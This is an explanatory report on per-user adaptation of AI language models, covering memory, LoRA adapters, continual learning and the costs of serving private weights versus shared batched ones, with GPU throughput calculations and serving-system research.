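# Per-user adaptation of AI models: what it costs to serve and to oversee

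## What can change for one user: context, memory, adapters and weights

Per-user adaptation means making an AI model behave differently for different people, based on what each person has told it, shown it or corrected in its work. The main case today is the large language model (LLM), which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most frontier companies use the same learned numbers for all their customers and adapt to a person only by changing the text that the model reads. Researchers and a few companies are experimenting with giving a person or a team some learned numbers of its own. The choice affects how much a model costs to run and how people can test, monitor and repair it.

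Suppose an assistant has worked for six months with a woman who runs a small translation agency. It now writes formally to one client and uses first names with another, sends the invoices on the 25th, keeps its emails to five lines because she kept cutting them, and reconciles her two sets of accounts by a method that took three attempts to get right. It did none of this on the first day, so something in the system must have changed, and the only candidates are the context, memory, adapters and weights.

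One option is to change the model itself. An LLM consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. They usually don't change after that. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, companies freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so a user who praises the model in a chat does not change them.

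The context can also change for one user. It is the text the model receives for one request, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the surrounding software has added. The output depends on both the weights and the context, so adding a line about the formal client changes the next letter to that client. The effect ends when the line is removed. A memory feature stores such lines in a database and adds some of them to later contexts, which is how a chatbot with fixed weights can seem to know a person. ChatGPT stores details about its users, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code keeps notes on their preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (2026).

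The agency's owner could also have the model fine-tuned, which means training a finished model further on new examples, here perhaps six months of corrected letters. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a second model as large as the first. An adapter is a much smaller set of extra trained parameters (the general term for a model's adjustable numbers) that changes how a model behaves while the model's own weights stay frozen. Many users can share the underlying model, which is called the base model.

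The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The weights in each layer of a network form large matrices, or grids of numbers. LoRA keeps such a matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096 (the 16 is the "rank"), together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many as W. Removing BA restores the base model exactly.

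Transformer likens LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them. Research partly supports the comparison. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that low-rank updates take in less new material than full fine-tuning but also disturb the base model's existing behavior less. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), a paper on fitting small models to individuals, cites this result in favor of the method. The agency's house style might well fit into an adapter, but it is less clear that an adapter is a good place for an invoice date.

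### Three levels of continual learning

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for changes in a system's behavior that come from experience after release. The term often suggests that the system's weights change, but *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly and distinguishes three levels according to where the change occurs.

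The lowest level is in-context continual learning, in which information builds up over a single session and affects later answers in it. Any chatbot does this. If the owner corrects a client's name, the assistant will get it right later in that session, but will lose the correction by the next session unless something else has stored it.

Storage-based continual learning adds an external store that the system can write to in one session and read from in another, while the weights stay fixed. Examples include chatbot memory features, agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) that edit their own files, and retrieval, which means searching stored text for relevant passages and adding them to the context. OpenAI's dots, described in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), are always-on agents that each have their own computer. An agent that kept working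 notes on such a computer could become quite specific to one person without any change to its weights.

Parameter-based continual learning changes a system's parameters in response to what happens after deployment, and the changes persist across sessions. For LLMs this mostly means changing the weights, although Pacchiardi and colleagues also count systems that revise their own architecture. They describe weight changes after deployment as still being researched, whereas in-context learning and memory features are already widely used.

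Let *z* stand for everything the system carries at a given moment, including earlier messages, stored notes, weights and settings. When an input *x* arrives, the system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both, *p*(output | *z*, *x*). If *z* stays fixed at its release value, the distribution depends only on *x*, so two people who type the same question are equally likely to get any given answer. Those probabilities can differ between people once *z* changes with each person's history.

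In the rest of this report, a variant is a base model together with the adapter, changed weights or stored memory that makes it behave differently for one user or group. Divergence is the difference in behavior between two variants of the same base model, or between a variant and the version the developer tested.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it has no continual learning at any level. By that standard, an ordinary chatbot is no longer frozen by the second message. "Frozen weights" is a narrower term, meaning only that the weights do not change between one release of a model and the next, so the translation agency's assistant could have frozen weights and still have six months of notes.

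The three levels also exclude new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning that a user starts, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out because neither is continuous or autonomous. That is reasonable for a paper on evaluating systems that keep changing, but a company with its own fine-tuned model still has a variant, even if the variant never changes again. The levels also do not specify who benefits from what the system learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both storage and parameters can change separately for each user or centrally for everyone.

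### Whose weights, and do they change?

Whether a model keeps learning is separate from whether it is personal, though people who talk about "a model that keeps learning" often picture a personal one. Weights can be shared by all users or specific to one, and in either case they can be frozen or updated, which makes four combinations.

| | Frozen between releases | Updated from experience |
|---|---|---|
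| **Shared by all users** | Claude or ChatGPT as most people use them | Cursor's coding model, Composer |
| **Particular to a user or customer** | A company's own fine-tuned GPT model | Research systems that keep adjusting a personal set of weights |

Memory does not appear in the table because it can accompany any of the four. If the translation agency's assistant is a current commercial product with a memory feature, it belongs in the top-left cell.

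Large AI companies normally serve users from shared, frozen weights. In February 2026, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how stable the values of AI agents would be once millions of them were working and interacting. Amodei replied that agents did not currently learn continuously and that Anthropic deployed them with "a fixed set of weights". Things could go wrong in any of the many situations agents would meet, he said, but it would be the same agent each time. Its alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intended, was therefore constant, which he said had made the problem easier.

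In the same interview, Amodei doubted that continual learning was necessary, though he said nobody knew yet, and he raised the possibility that doing without it might be one way to keep AI safe. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he had said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Together, these remarks suggest that fixed weights could be a deliberate choice for Anthropic, and not just the result of an unsolved technical problem.

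The claim that it is the same agent each time is true of the weights but less true of behavior. The translation agency's assistant and the accountant's next door may share every weight and still answer the same email differently, because their notes differ. Pacchiardi and colleagues start from this kind of difference when they argue that tests at release are not enough.

When a model is due to shut down, OpenAI also advises developers to run representative requests on that model and its replacement, and to compare the outputs before switching. The comparison would be of little use if either model changed from day to day.

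For years, AI companies have offered models whose weights are tuned for one customer and then frozen. OpenAI opened a self-service fine-tuning platform for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Google lets Vertex AI customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. Most buyers are organizations, so these models are usually tuned for a company or product and seldom for one person. Researchers have also adapted models to individuals. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) describes a design that trains a separate LoRA adapter on each persona's history and leaves the base model unchanged. The adapters captured personal style faithfully, but they also confidently made up facts that were not in the history.

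OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning and notified developers in May 2026. According to an email that a customer quoted on the company's developer forum, under the heading *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. An organization that has built a product on its own variant of a GPT model will soon be unable to retrain that variant, and OpenAI will decide when it stops running.

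Many people imagine an AI that gets to know them as having weights that are both personal and updated. This is the least developed of the four combinations, though research is active. *WASP* (2026), for instance, concerns continual weight adaptation for personalization, in which the weights are updated as a user's data streams in. Google's Titans architecture has some of the necessary parts, since it pairs a frozen core model with a small memory module that updates its own weights in real time when it encounters something surprising. If each user had a module of that kind, the agency's assistant could change slightly after every working day. The startup First Person Labs, which came out of stealth in November 2026, wants to make models more personal than today's memory features do, as Hornstein reported.

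### One model that learns from everyone

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, already keeps updating the weights that its users share. It retrains the agent's model, Composer, on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from interactions with the current version. It converts users' reactions into scores, uses the scores to adjust all the weights, tests the new version, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

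Jackson and colleagues report modest gains. In a comparison on live traffic with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Each of these versions could be considered a release, in which case Composer's weights are also frozen, for five hours at a time. Composer differs from a conventional release partly because it is updated more often. But its users' behavior also changes the weights, which in turn affect how users behave, and each new version must pass a test suite before it is deployed. Amodei's description of fixed weights includes nothing like this loop. Whether Cursor counts as a frontier lab is debatable, since it has built on open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it is not a marginal case. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,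 reports that the later Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning settings.

Elon Musk's company xAI may be doing something similar. Musk promised weekly upgrades to its model Grok 4.20 in March 2026, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. This is weak evidence of a second departure, because a weekly upgrade could mean new weights but could equally mean new instructions or tools around the old weights.

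Composer learns from its users collectively and does not adapt to each one. Suppose one programmer always deletes the comments Composer writes in her code. Her deletions go into the scores along with everyone else's reactions. If most people keep the comments, the next version will still write them, including for her. The method depends on this pooling because, as Jackson and colleagues write, the training signal is noisy and takes large batches of data to show any progress. One person's afternoon of work is unlikely to supply that much data.

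The same is true of any company that trains its next chatbot on its customers' conversations, though the updates come less often. The translation agency's six months of corrections might make the next release very slightly better at business letters in general. They would not add the agency's invoicing schedule to the model, and if they did, her data would have leaked into a model that strangers use. If the assistant is to use such details only for her, they have to be stored in something that belongs to her variant, such as a set of notes or an adapter.

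Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations, and that training on real interactions suits this because the company can choose whose interactions to use. If Cursor trained Composer on the work of one firm's programmers, that firm would have its own version of the weights, which could change several times a day.

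## Why serving everyone from the same weights is cheap

A firm with its own version of Composer would need machines to run it, and those machines could not answer anyone else's requests while they held the firm's weights. A large firm might keep them busy, but one person almost certainly could not. Idle machines cost far more than storing the extra weights because of how a model produces text.

### Prefill and decode

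When the owner of the translation agency asks her assistant to draft a letter, the model works in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, including the company's instructions, her notes and the client's email. For every token, the model computes intermediate results that it will need for later tokens, and the server stores them in the KV cache. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes the letter one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so a 300-token letter takes about 300 passes through the network.

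The weights are too large to stay next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, holds them in its main memory and moves them to those circuits piece by piece on each pass. This matters little in prefill, because a single read of the weights serves thousands of prompt tokens. In decode for a single user, the same read produces one token, and the arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that read.

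Servers avoid most of this waste by decoding for many users together. At each step, the GPU reads the weights once and applies them to the latest token of every request in the batch. It must also read each request's separate KV cache.

### How much a batch saves

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 140 GB of weights, and a request of 1,024 tokens adds 0.31 GB of KV cache, according to Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*. Suppose it runs on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which together can read about 26.8 TB of memory per second. If W is the size of the weights, K the size of one request's cache and B the number of requests in the batch, then

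time per step = (W + B × K) / bandwidth.

For a single request, each step reads 140.31 GB and takes 5.2 milliseconds, so the user gets at most about 190 tokens per second. For a batch of 100 requests, each step reads 171 GB and takes 6.4 milliseconds but produces 100 tokens, so the server's total output is about 15,700 tokens per second. This is 82 times the output for a single request, and each user's text arrives 18% more slowly.

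If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, generating a million tokens costs about $23 for the lone user and 28 cents for the batch. The cost per token is proportional to W/B + K, so a larger batch reduces W/B but doesn't change K.

Larger batches eventually stop saving money, because the arithmetic grows with the batch and at some point takes longer than the memory reads. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, derived this point in a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Reiner Pope*). For a model that uses all its weights on every token, it is roughly 300 requests per batch on most GPUs. Requests also don't have to wait long to join a batch. Pope says a new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full, so a request that has just missed one gets its next token within about 40 milliseconds.

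The example leaves out prefill, communication between GPUs and the inefficiencies of real software. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates some of these by fitting a similar calculation to 111 test runs of the model Kimi K2.5. The GPUs achieved about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each token took about 5 extra milliseconds. With those corrections, the lone user of the 70-billion-parameter model would get about 45 tokens per second, and the batch of 100 would get about 3,800 in total. Both figures are less than a quarter of the original ones, but the advantage of the batch hardly changes.

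The example also omits speculative decoding and long contexts, both of which reduce the advantage of sharing weights. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which gets more out of each read of the weights. Epoch AI puts the gain at about threefold for decoding and notes that it lowers the optimal batch size. Long contexts reduce the advantage more. At 25,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents according to Epoch AI, each request in the example would need about 7.6 GB of cache. Only 66 requests would then fit in the server's 640 GB of memory alongside the weights, and the batch would produce about 15 times as much as a lone request, compared with 82 times for the short requests. People whose assistants carry long histories therefore gain less from sharing weights, though a fifteenfold difference is still large.

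### What operators report

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published figures for one day of its service in February 2025, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Each eight-GPU decoding machine produced about 14,800 tokens per second, and each reply arrived at 20 to 22 tokens per second. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that each machine was writing roughly 700 replies at a time.

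Outside engineers got similar results with DeepSeek's model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a run on 96 H100s that reached 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-GPU machine, at about 20 cents per million output tokens.

Operators can also choose smaller batches, which make each reply faster and more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens on H100s at $0.44 when each user receives 45 tokens per second and $1.16 when each receives 71. Some AI companies sell "fast modes" that make the same trade-off. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, described one as 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, and Pope attributed the difference mainly to batch size.

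### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

DeepSeek's models, like many of the largest current ones, are mixtures of experts. Much of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic.

Mixture-of-experts routing saves much less weight reading than computation when batches are large. Different tokens go to different experts, so a large batch needs almost all of them and the GPUs must read almost all the weights. But each expert handles only part of the batch. If the router picks one expert in eight for each token, a batch of 100 tokens gives each expert about 12, and the operator needs a batch of 800 to give each expert 100.

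Pope's rule for the batch size is therefore to multiply 300 by the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope took that ratio to be eight for DeepSeek, which gives a batch of 2,400. Pope added that operators generally go higher, perhaps to two or three times that size, because real hardware is less efficient than the calculation assumes. The parameter counts from the same lecture give a ratio of 19 and a batch of more than 5,000 before any such increase, so 2,400 may be low.

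Epoch AI got a smaller number than Pope for Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GPUs. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, total output rose until about 870 people were using the rack at once. With 25,000-token prompts, output stopped rising at about 130 people. The two estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI counted the arithmetic of prefill, which can use the circuits that decode leaves idle, and Pope did not. Pope's figure may be the better guide to machines that only decode, and according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all run the two stages on separate machines.

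By either estimate, serving a frontier-sized model efficiently takes hundreds or thousands of simultaneous requests. Pope calculates that a batch of 2,000 requests produces about 128,000 tokens per second, and compares this with Google's Gemini, which was then serving at least a thousand times as many. A private copy of such a model would be especially wasteful because it would keep 700 billion parameters in memory for one user while using only 37 billion at a time.

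### A private copy for each of a million users

Suppose a company fully fine-tunes Llama 3 70B for each of a million users. Each copy takes up 140 GB, for a total of 140 petabytes. Cloud companies have typically charged around 2 cents per gigabyte per month for ordinary storage, or $2.80 per user per month. That would be a noticeable but not prohibitive part of a $20 subscription.

To answer a user, a copy must be in GPU memory rather than ordinary storage, and holding all million copies there would take two million H100s. The copies total 140 petabytes, which is about 18% of the memory in all the GB200 and GB300 racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so a copy for each of them would need more than 100 times the memory of all those racks.

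Nearly all of this hardware would be idle. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day at that time, which is about 3.6 per weekly user each day. If each reply were 800 tokens long, a private copy on the eight-GPU server would be in use for about 15 seconds a day.

A provider could instead keep the copies in storage and load each one when its user writes, but loading is slow. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He et al., 2026) found that a model of about 70 billion parameters took around 160 seconds to start, and models above 400 billion took around 300. Models that were already running began to answer in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds. Loading also uses up capacity, because the GPUs can do nothing else in the meantime.

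A formula from Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, shows how much. If M models each receive λ requests per second at random times, and each request occupies a machine for T seconds, the expected number of models in use at any moment is

M × (1 − e^(−λT)).

Here M is a million and λ is 3.6 messages a day, or about 0.00004 per second. T is 4 seconds if loading is instant and about 164 seconds if loading takes 160 seconds. The results below count only decode and assume that messages arrive evenly through the day.

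| Arrangement for a million users | Eight-GPU servers needed |
|---|---|
| Every private copy stays in GPU memory | 250,000 |
| Private copies load on request, in 160 seconds | About 6,800 |
| Private copies load instantly | About 170 |
| All users share one set of weights | 3 |

Faster loading would therefore remove most of the waste, and engineers are making progress on it. Yuan and colleagues cut the time to the first token by a factor of up to 7.2. Xiang and colleagues cut the start-up time of a 13-billion-parameter model from as much as 26.9 seconds to under one second by reusing the serving software and keeping the weights in the server's ordinary memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model took 138 to 201 seconds to start from storage, but about 11 seconds when its weights were already in ordinary memory.

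The servers in Yuan's tests had 2 TB of that memory, enough for only 14 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, so an operator with a million copies would have to guess which users were about to send a message. Even if the right copies were always loaded in time, the company would still need about 170 servers instead of three, because requests that use different weights cannot share a read from memory.

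The comparison changes if the user already owns the hardware. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB, and a laptop with enough memory can run it for one person without taking up capacity that an AI company could have sold to someone else. The owner of the translation agency could have private weights this way today, but would have to use a much smaller model.

### Pooling, caching and uneven demand

Sharing weights also makes it easier to keep servers busy, because the operator can send a request to whichever one has room. If each server holds different weights, a request may have to wait for a busy server while others are free.

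Alibaba's cloud service has had this problem with only a few hundred models. Xiang and colleagues, some of whom work there, examined 167.6 million requests to 779 models. The least popular 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Those GPUs averaged fewer than 0.2 requests per second each, while a GPU serving a single popular model could typically handle several.

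Xiang's team then built a system that switches a GPU between models partway through their replies. In a trial deployment with tens of models, it cut the GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213. This is the best evidence that serving separate weights can be less wasteful than it first appears. But the system supported at most seven models per GPU, and even an unpopular model in a public marketplace probably gets more traffic than one person would generate.

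Sharing weights also saves work on the start of the prompt. A chatbot's instructions are usually the same for all its users, so a server can run prefill on them once and reuse that part of the KV cache for everyone. A fully fine-tuned copy needs its own cache because different weights produce different intermediate results from the same words.

Suppose the million users above share instructions that are 5,000 tokens long. Processing those instructions afresh for every message would occupy almost four additional eight-GPU servers, even at the GPUs' full rated speed. That is more servers than it takes to write all the replies. DeepSeek reported that 56.3% of input tokens came from a stored cache. Some of those tokens must have come from earlier turns of the same conversation, which a private copy could also reuse, so the figure overstates how much processing is saved by sharing between users.

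Sharing also evens out demand. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) found that peak traffic in several companies' records was between 2 and 20 times the average. Starting another copy of a model takes minutes (*MOLT*, 2026), so operators have to keep spare capacity for such peaks. By default, one platform aims to use only 60% of its GPU capacity.

One user's demand is far more uneven than a crowd's, since at any moment she is either waiting for a reply or not. If an average of 200 unrelated users are waiting at any moment, chance moves the total by only about 7%, and the same few spare servers can cover any of those users.

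Pooling cannot smooth out the daily cycle, because many people work at the same hours. DeepSeek used 278 machines at its peak and about 227 on average, and gave the spare ones to research and training at night. The blogger mlechner argues in *The Economics of LLM Inference* that this gives AI labs a lasting cost advantage. A company that hosts one or two models for its own staff has little else to run at 3 a.m., so it pays for idle hardware.

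### When one user can fill a batch

A batch needs many requests at once, but they can all come from one customer. That customer could run many agents on the same problem, all using the same private weights, and the agents might fill a batch by themselves.

If 100 agents share a private copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and write continuously, the server produces the same 15,700 tokens per second as it would for 100 unrelated users, at the same 28 cents per million tokens. Loading the copy takes 160 seconds, or about 4% of an hour's work, and the operator can give the server to someone else when the work is done. The agents can also share the cache for any instructions they have in common.

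Agents often stop to wait for a web page or a test result. If each agent writes a third of the time, the customer needs about 300 of them to keep 100 requests in progress. They must also all use the same version of the weights for their requests to run in one batch. A system that learned from the work could update all the agents together, but updating each agent's weights separately would split the batch.

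A frontier-sized model needs much more traffic to keep its hardware busy. Pope's figure of 128,000 tokens per second is about 11 billion tokens a day. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which Epoch AI estimates buys about 5 million output tokens at Claude Opus 4.7 prices. About 2,200 engineers would have to spend that much to keep one such deployment busy. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, enough to keep about seven deployments busy if one token in 26 was output, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for this kind of work.

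This exception could matter for large companies and for research projects that run hundreds of agents at a time. A team of 20 would probably qualify only with a smaller model or for short bursts of work. The owner of the translation agency, who might send a few dozen requests a day, is far from qualifying. For her to have personal weights on a company's servers at a reasonable price, they will have to be a small addition, such as an adapter, to a shared base model.

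## What it costs to serve an adapter for each user

A server can use one copy of the base model for all its users and give each user their own adapter, but it then has to do some extra work for each of them. The amount of extra work depends on how large the adapters are and how many different ones the server needs at once.

### How adapters share a batch

Let x be the row of numbers that represents one token when it reaches a weight matrix W. The base model computes xW. With a LoRA adapter, the result is

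y = xW + xAB,

where A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. (Papers on serving put x on the left, so the product written earlier as BA becomes AB.) If W has d_in rows and d_out columns and the rank is r, then A is d_in by r and B is r by d_out. The adapter therefore adds r(d_in + d_out) numbers for each matrix it modifies.

In Llama 3 70B, most of the weights are in the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Each matrix is 8,192 by 28,672 (or the reverse) and holds about 235 million numbers. A rank-64 adapter for one matrix holds 64 × (8,192 + 28,672) numbers, or about 2.4 million, which is 1% of the matrix's size. The model has three such matrices in each of its 80 layers, so adapting all of them takes 566 million numbers, or about 1.1 GB at two bytes each. Chen and colleagues give the size of a rank-64 adapter for this model as 1.05 GB.

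The server stacks the x rows of all the requests in a batch and multiplies them by W in one operation, reading W once. Then, for each request, it multiplies x by that user's A to get 64 numbers, multiplies those by the user's B, and adds the result to that user's row of xW. These per-request steps add about 1% to the arithmetic for xW. The server never multiplies A by B, because the product would be as large as W.

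The extra memory reading matters more. In the earlier example of 100 requests to Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, the server read 171 GB at each step. If the requests come from 100 people, each with their own rank-64 adapter, it must read another 105 GB. Each step then takes 10.3 milliseconds instead of 6.4, and a million tokens cost 46 cents instead of 28. At rank 16 they would cost 33 cents. On the same assumptions, a million tokens from a private copy of the whole model, used by one person, cost $23, so adapters avoid nearly all of that expense.

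Two research systems published in 2024, Punica and S-LoRA, established this method. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* that earlier software launched a separate GPU program, called a kernel, for each request's adapter, which lost much of the benefit of batching. Punica's kernel processes many different adapters in one operation. S-LoRA keeps thousands of adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies only the active ones to the GPU, where they share a memory pool with the KV caches.

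### Why experts make adapters larger

Adapters for Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, are about six times as large as those for Llama 3 70B, even though the Qwen model has less than half as many parameters. Chen and colleagues report that a rank-64 Qwen adapter takes up 6.18 GB, so 100 GB of GPU memory can hold 95 Llama adapters but only 16 Qwen adapters.

This is because every expert has its own matrices, and each matrix needs its own A and B. With 128 experts in each of 48 layers and three matrices per expert, a full adapter for the Qwen model has over 18,000 pairs of thin matrices, compared with 240 for the Llama model. Each pair also saves less, because LoRA saves proportionally more on large matrices, and a mixture of experts replaces those with many small ones. An expert's matrix is 2,048 by 768, or about 1.6 million numbers, and its rank-64 adapter has about 180,000,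 or 11% as many.

An operator could leave the experts unchanged and adapt only the attention matrices, which the model uses to relate tokens to one another. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) notes that the original version of LoRA adapted just two kinds of attention matrix. For the Qwen model, a rank-64 adapter on all the attention matrices would take up about 0.1 GB. But researchers often suspect that feed-forward layers, which include the experts, store a model's factual knowledge, so an attention-only adapter might well learn the translation agency's tone but have more trouble with its terminology. This is a guess, and the saving is large enough that a company hosting personal adapters would have good reason to test it.

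### When the adapters do not fit

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a server has more adapters than its GPUs can hold. They ran four copies of Mixtral 8x7B, another mixture-of-experts model, each on two GPUs. They served 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each, or 433 GB in total. Once the model weights were loaded, the eight GPUs had only about 392 GB left for both adapters and KV caches.

The researchers varied the share of adapters that could be in GPU memory at once from 10% to 50%. They wanted 95% of requests to receive their first token within a quarter of a second, not counting prefill. With little room for adapters, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds.

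Such waits come from queueing, not from copying the adapters, since moving 1.69 GB from ordinary memory to a GPU takes a few hundredths of a second. A request whose adapter isn't in GPU memory must wait until other requests finish and free some space. Meanwhile, the batch is smaller than it could be, so the GPUs produce fewer tokens per second while more requests arrive. The experiment lasted 300 seconds, so waits of this length suggest that the queue was growing.

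The most popular tenth of the adapters in the test also received about three quarters of the requests, so keeping only those in memory should have helped a great deal. Requests for personal adapters would not be concentrated in this way, which made the test somewhat easier in this respect than serving an adapter for each user.

Adding servers is inefficient because each new pair of GPUs must hold another 94 GB copy of Mixtral before it has room for any adapters. Spreading one copy over more GPUs avoids the duplication, but the GPUs then spend more time communicating. InfiniLoRA, Chen and colleagues' system, moves the adapters to a separate server that several copies of the base model share. At each mixture-of-experts layer, a machine running the base model sends x to the adapter server, which computes xAB while the base-model machine computes xW. The base-model machine then adds the results.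 An operator can make room for more adapters by enlarging the adapter server, without buying memory for more copies of the base model.

InfiniLoRA handled 3.05 times as many requests per second as existing systems under the same strict latency limits. Chen and colleagues call this figure an average in one place and a maximum in another, so the typical gain may be smaller. They also report a 54% improvement in the share of adapters that met the limits. The design makes large collections of adapters more practical, but the GPUs in the adapter server still cost money.

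### Different adapters slow each other down

Adapters that fit in memory can still slow each other down. Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 adapter and a rank-128 adapter from the same copy of Llama 7B. The 95th-percentile wait for the first token on rank-8 requests was 84% longer than on a server that handled the same number of rank-8 requests alone. This happens because the kernels from Punica and S-LoRA allocate resources based on the highest rank in the batch, so a small adapter takes up as many resources as a large one.

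The LoRAServe system groups adapters of similar rank on the same servers and moves them as demand changes. A server that lacks an adapter fetches it from another server's memory over a fast network. On records from an unnamed company, LoRAServe needed up to 50% fewer GPUs than earlier systems to meet the same latency targets. Mixed ranks are mainly a problem for hosts whose customers bring their own adapters. A provider that trained an adapter for each user could avoid most of the problem by giving every adapter the same rank.

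The number of different adapters in a batch is harder to control. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the batch at 256 requests and raised the number of adapters from 8 to 128. The median time per step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 for Mistral 7B, so the server time per token more than doubled for both models.

Some of that is waste in the software. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, sets aside enough blocks of GPU work for the entire batch each time it processes an adapter, even if only a few requests use that adapter. An adapter that serves 10 requests in a batch of 256 needs one block but gets sixteen, and the other fifteen start and exit without doing any work. With 128 adapters, setting aside only enough blocks for the largest group of requests that share an adapter cut the time spent on LoRA by about 28%.

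Li and colleagues also propose stopping use of the adapter partway through a reply. LoRazor always applies the adapter in prefill and may keep it for the first few tokens of the answer, then lets the base model generate the rest. On a set of medical questions, dropping the adapter after one token skipped 92% of the adapter work in decode and lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on mathematics and science questions. When Mistral 7B wrote database queries, dropping the adapter after two tokens was worse than dropping it before the first, apparently because the adapter began queries in a form that the base model could not complete.

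The right moment to release an adapter varies, so LoRazor can either use a fixed cutoff for each adapter or train a small predictor to decide for each request. To train the predictor, Li and colleagues paused replies at various points and finished each one twice, with and without the adapter. A point counted as risky if only the version with the adapter gave the right answer. Together with the better-sized launches, early release let the server handle up to 3.02 times as many requests, with an average accuracy loss of 1.82 percentage points, or 2.89% of the original score.

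That could be a good trade for a medical quiz, but it is less clear for a personal adapter, which is meant to make the output suit one person. The base model would probably keep a formal tone the adapter had set, but it might sign off in a way the agency's client dislikes, and a test of right and wrong answers would not detect that. Each adapter would also need its own cutoff or predictor, and one person's history may not contain enough examples to set it well.

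### Why users with adapters cannot share a cache

Adapters, like private copies, prevent users from sharing the stored results for a chatbot's standard instructions. Those results, the KV cache, consist of two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *ELORA*, write the keys for a user with adapter t as

K_t = (W_K + A_t B_t)h,

where h is the model's current representation of the text and W_K is the base model's key matrix. The values have the same form. Two users with different adapters will therefore get different keys and values from identical instructions.

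Adapting only the feed-forward matrices does not solve the problem. The first layer's keys and values would be the same for everyone, but its feed-forward part would produce a different h for each user, so the keys and values in every later layer would differ too.

For Llama 3 70B, the cache for 5,000 tokens of instructions takes up about 1.5 GB, more than the rank-64 adapter. A provider would have to either store this cache for each user or process the instructions again whenever the user writes.

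Shi and colleagues found that, on average, 42.4% of the KV cache that vLLM held in GPU memory was unusable because the server had removed the matching adapter. ELORA prevents this by recording which cache entries depend on each adapter and removing those entries before the adapter. It also lets adapters and caches share one pool of memory, and keeps the ones it estimates will save the most time. In tests with 20 to 100 adapters, ELORA reduced the average wait for the first token by 45.7% and raised the peak load it could handle by 78.9%.

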